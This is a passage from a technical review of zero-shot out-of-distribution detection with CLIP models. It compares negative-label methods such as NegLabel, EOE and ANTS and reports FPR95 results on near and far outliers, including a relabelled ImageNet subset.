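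Two other details weaken the comparison. Jiang and colleagues cite OpenAI's original CLIP as their model, so the weights probably differ from CLIPN's. NegLabel's result depends heavily on the prompt template. Its average FPR95 is 25.40% with "The nice {label}." but 36.78%, worse than CLIPN's, with the ordinary "A photo of a {label}." Jiang and colleagues compared templates on the same four outlier collections that they use for the main results, so some of NegLabel's lead may come from choosing the template on the test data.

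A long list of names does not always help, because the source of the words matters too. When Jiang and colleagues replaced WordNet with titles of English Wikipedia articles, average FPR95 rose to 47.78%, worse than the 43.93% they list for MCM without any negative labels.

### The missing close relatives

NegMining's preference for distant words protects real dogs from rejection, but it removes the names that near outliers need.

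NegMining compares each candidate name with its 50th most similar known class, which affects the names it leaves out. ImageNet has over 100 dog classes, so even the 50th most similar class to "Dutch shepherd", a breed outside ImageNet, is probably another dog. NegMining would therefore rank the name as very close to the known classes and leave it out. A name that resembles only a few known classes, such as "ticket kiosk", which is similar to "cash machine", is more likely to be kept. The problem should be worst where many known classes are related, which is also where CLIP is most likely to confuse an outlier with one of them.

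Jiang and colleagues' tests with similar classes gave mixed results. With 10 known ImageNet classes and 20 related outlier classes, NegLabel had an FPR95 of 5.10%, about the same as the 5.00% that Ming and colleagues published for MCM. With 100 known classes and 10 related outlier classes, NegLabel lowered FPR95 from 60.00% to 40.20%. Distant words therefore sometimes help with related classes, but NegLabel still accepted two in five of those outliers. NegLabel did worse than CLIPN on the CIFAR-10 outliers and the OpenOOD near outliers in the previous section.

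### Asking a language model for better names

EOE (Cao et al., 2024) replaces the dictionary with a language model, which generates plausible outlier classes from the known class names. EOE then scores images much as NegLabel does, with an added penalty term.

The user has to choose between three prompts for the language model:

- The far-outlier prompt asks for classes that look like the known ones but have no direct relation to them.
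- The near-outlier prompt asks for visually similar categories from other groups.
- The fine-grained prompt asks for species that are missing from the known list.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* compares all three EOE prompts on several outlier collections, with 500 generated names and results averaged over eight models. On NINCO, the fine-grained prompt lowers FPR95 from MCM's 60.9% to 46.8%, while the near-outlier prompt gives 61.7%. On Places, the fine-grained prompt is the worst of the three at 66.9%, against 58.7% for MCM. EOE therefore works well only if the user correctly guesses what kind of outlier to expect. The answers also vary between runs of the same prompt, and on NINCO the standard deviation for the fine-grained prompt was 11.1 points.

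NegRefine (Ansari et al., 2025) refines the list of negative labels by removing proper nouns and subcategories of known classes. If "dog" is a known class, for example, "poodle" is a harmful negative label because it takes probability away from "dog" when the image shows a poodle. Removing such words should reduce false rejections of images of known classes, but it can't add a near outlier's name if the list lacks it.

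InterNeg and TINS, both from 2026, choose or learn negative labels by their distance to images instead of to class names. This is closer to what a detector needs, because a label like "lawn" may be far from the name of every dog breed and still match many dog photographs, since dogs often stand on grass. Jiang and colleagues considered choosing labels that are far from known-class images, but a zero-shot method has no such images. TINS uses them, so it is not zero-shot.

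### Learning names from suspected outliers

The methods so far choose their names before seeing any outliers. In *ANTS*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead use the images the detector receives during use. They argue that NegLabel's and EOE's words lie far from real outlier images in CLIP's embedding space because both methods choose words without using those images. They also criticise EOE for generating names of lookalikes for every known class, when outliers usually resemble only some of those classes. The unnecessary names can match images of known classes and cause false rejections.

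ANTS starts by running NegLabel on past test images and saving the ones with the lowest scores as suspected outliers. A multimodal language model then describes each saved image in fewer than eight words, without using the known class that CLIP assigned to it. One description is "A boat on water under a cloudy sky." These descriptions serve as negative labels meant for far outliers.

A general description of a wolf could also fit a dog, so ANTS builds a separate list for near outliers. It counts how often CLIP assigned past test images to each known class and keeps the most frequent classes. For an image and one of these classes, the multimodal model generates the names of five other classes that look similar to both. One such list includes "muffin" and "croissant".

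ANTS computes NegLabel's score with each list and combines the two:

$$S=\lambda S_{\text{sentences}}+(1-\lambda)S_{\text{names}},\qquad \lambda=\frac{1-a}{(1-a)+(1-b)}$$

Here $a$ is the average score of the suspected outliers with the sentences, and $b$ is their average score with the names. The list that gives suspected outliers lower familiarity scores gets more weight. For example, if $a$ is 0.2 and $b$ is 0.6, $\lambda$ is 0.67, and the sentences count for two thirds of the final score. The user therefore doesn't have to say in advance whether to expect near or far outliers.

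Zhu and colleagues report that ANTS improves on the previous best FPR95 on ImageNet by 3.1% for far outliers and 3.25% for near ones, presumably in percentage points. The gain on near outliers is encouraging because ANTS also improves on far ones, but both gains are small compared with the errors that remain on near outliers in other tests.

ANTS can also have trouble finding near outliers. A wolf that scores almost as high as a dog is unlikely to be among NegLabel's suspected outliers. ANTS may still detect wolves from the class counts, since many wolves would make "dog" unusually frequent. This excess is easy to notice in a test with equal numbers of images per known class, but in ordinary use "dog" may be frequent simply because people photograph many dogs. ANTS also needs a history of test images before it can adapt, so it offers little help with the first few.

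### How much the right names would help

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* measures how much error comes from missing names. The researchers started with 2,597 ImageNet validation images that an earlier relabelling project had marked as uncertain or as showing none of the 1,000 classes. Two annotators judged each image independently, with access to a description from GPT-5.4, reverse image search results, the original label and lists of easily confused classes. When they disagreed, a third annotator joined them to review the image.

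The annotators agreed that 655 of the images show something outside the 1,000 classes, and they gave each one a specific label. They found a known class in another 962 and couldn't decide on the remaining 980. The 655 outliers have 522 different labels, and just over half are close relatives of their original class. One shows a tayra, a South American relative of the weasel, that ImageNet labels as a weasel. Others are less closely related, such as a cloud-filled sky labeled "wool". As in ImageNet-X, known images and outliers come from the same collection.

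The researchers tested eight CLIP-type models with different lists of negative labels, keeping the known names and NegLabel's scoring formula the same. EOE also used its penalty term. The lists were:

- EOE's 500 names from the fine-grained prompt, the best of its three prompts on these images.
- 5,000 distant WordNet words chosen by NegMining, which worked better than 10,000 for seven of the eight models.
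- About 19,600 sibling names from GPT-5.4, which listed 20 easily confused things for each known class.
- The 522 true labels of the outliers, which no real user would have.

The table shows FPR95 for three of the models and the mean over all eight. The first results column is for the best of seven detectors that don't use negative labels.

| Model | No negative labels | EOE | WordNet | Siblings | WordNet and siblings | True names |
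|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | 87.0% | 79.7% | 80.2% | 73.4% | 71.7% | 33.6% |
| OpenCLIP-H/14 | 72.5% | 68.2% | 71.1% | 53.6% | 54.4% | 8.7% |
| SigLIP2-g | 71.8% | 64.6% | 68.9% | 51.3% | 51.2% | 6.0% |
| Mean of eight | 77.8% | 70.2% | 74.6% | 58.6% | 58.8% | 13.8% |

Distant WordNet words improve the mean by only 3.2 points, and they make detection worse for two of the eight models. Sibling names improve the mean by 19.2 points and beat the WordNet words with every model. With 655 outliers, a single FPR95 figure has a margin of error of up to about 4 points, so the 16-point difference between the two lists is too large to be due to chance. The 0.2-point difference between the siblings alone and the combined list is well within that margin.

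Even with sibling names, the models accept more than half of the outliers. Giving them the outliers' true names cuts the mean acceptance rate to 13.8%. The researchers conclude that the models represent the images well enough to solve the test, and that the choice of words limits their performance.

This is convincing for the larger models, since five of the eight have an FPR95 below 10% with the true names. It is less convincing for CLIP-B/16, the model used for most results in this field, which still accepts a third of the outliers. For that model, both the words and the image or text vectors must be part of the problem.

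Missing names matter much less for far outliers. On the standard ImageNet test, Jiang and colleagues found that replacing NegLabel's words with the outliers' true names lowered CLIP-B/16's average FPR95 from 25.40% to 14.69%. On the 655 images, replacing WordNet words with the true names lowers the same model's FPR95 from 80.2% to 33.6%, a drop more than four times as large.

The true-name result probably overstates what a better list could achieve, because the list of true names both contains the right words and leaves out thousands of wrong ones. Any sibling name on a list can also match known images. Suppose a dog photograph has a similarity of 0.30 to "dog" and 0.29 and 0.28 to two sibling names. At $\tau=0.01$, its familiarity score falls to about 0.67. If many known images score this low, the threshold must fall too, and more outliers get through. Adding the 522 true names to the 19,600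 generated ones would show how much of the gain comes from having the right words, but *Fi-ImageNet-1k* doesn't report that test.

The choice of images may also favour naming. Annotators kept an image only if they could give it a specific label, and they left out 980 that stayed ambiguous. Any list of names would have more trouble with an unfamiliar object that people struggle to name, because there might be no right word to include.

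### No single list suits every outlier

Sibling names do badly on far outliers. The same researchers tested the lists on thirteen other collections, and these are the mean FPR95 figures for five of them:

| Outliers | WordNet | Siblings | WordNet and siblings | True names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 1.2% | 40.4% | 5.2% | not available |
| Places | 47.7% | 73.4% | 63.1% | not available |
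| NINCO | 44.9% | 50.4% | 40.7% | 5.3% |
| SSB-hard | 62.3% | 61.8% | 57.6% | 22.9% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 66.3% | 55.5% | 53.6% | 17.0% |

A list of things that resemble ImageNet classes contains few of the plant names that would identify the iNaturalist images. Combining it with WordNet adds most of those names, and the combined list does best on eight of the thirteen collections. But its FPR95 on Places is 63.1%, worse than the 47.7% for WordNet alone, probably because the names of similar things also take probability from known images.

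Generating more sibling names doesn't reliably solve the problem either. On NINCO, FPR95 fell from 49.9% with 5 names per known class to 40.6% with 60. On the 655 images, FPR95 levelled off at around 59% with 20 to 40 names per class and rose to 60.9% with all of the roughly 74 that the language model produced over ten runs.

### A vague target or a guessed one

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* tests no negated prompts, so its results apply to them only indirectly. It finds that the larger models can tell a tayra from a weasel when given both names. The earlier evidence that CLIP's image vectors are part of the problem with near outliers therefore applies less to these models. If their image vectors already separate the two animals, a trained "no weasel" text could in principle use the same difference.

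It would be harder to get right than the name "tayra", however, because a single vector would have to match tayras, skies and everything else that isn't a weasel.

Negating the known classes has the advantage that nobody has to guess the outliers in advance. CLIPN's "no weasel" prompt applies to a tayra even if nobody anticipated tayras. A name-based detector without "tayra" on its list needs another word on the list to match the animal better than "weasel" does.

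A list of names works with any CLIP-type model once that model's text encoder has processed it, whereas CLIPN's "no" encoder works with only one image encoder. Users can also read the list, remove a word that causes false rejections, or add an outlier they expect. Someone building a dog detector for a region with wolves should add "wolf", because the correct name is likely to work better than any general negation.

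Negation would be most useful for outliers that such a user doesn't expect. Running CLIPN on the 655 images, with and without the sibling names, would show whether it catches outliers whose names are missing from the list.
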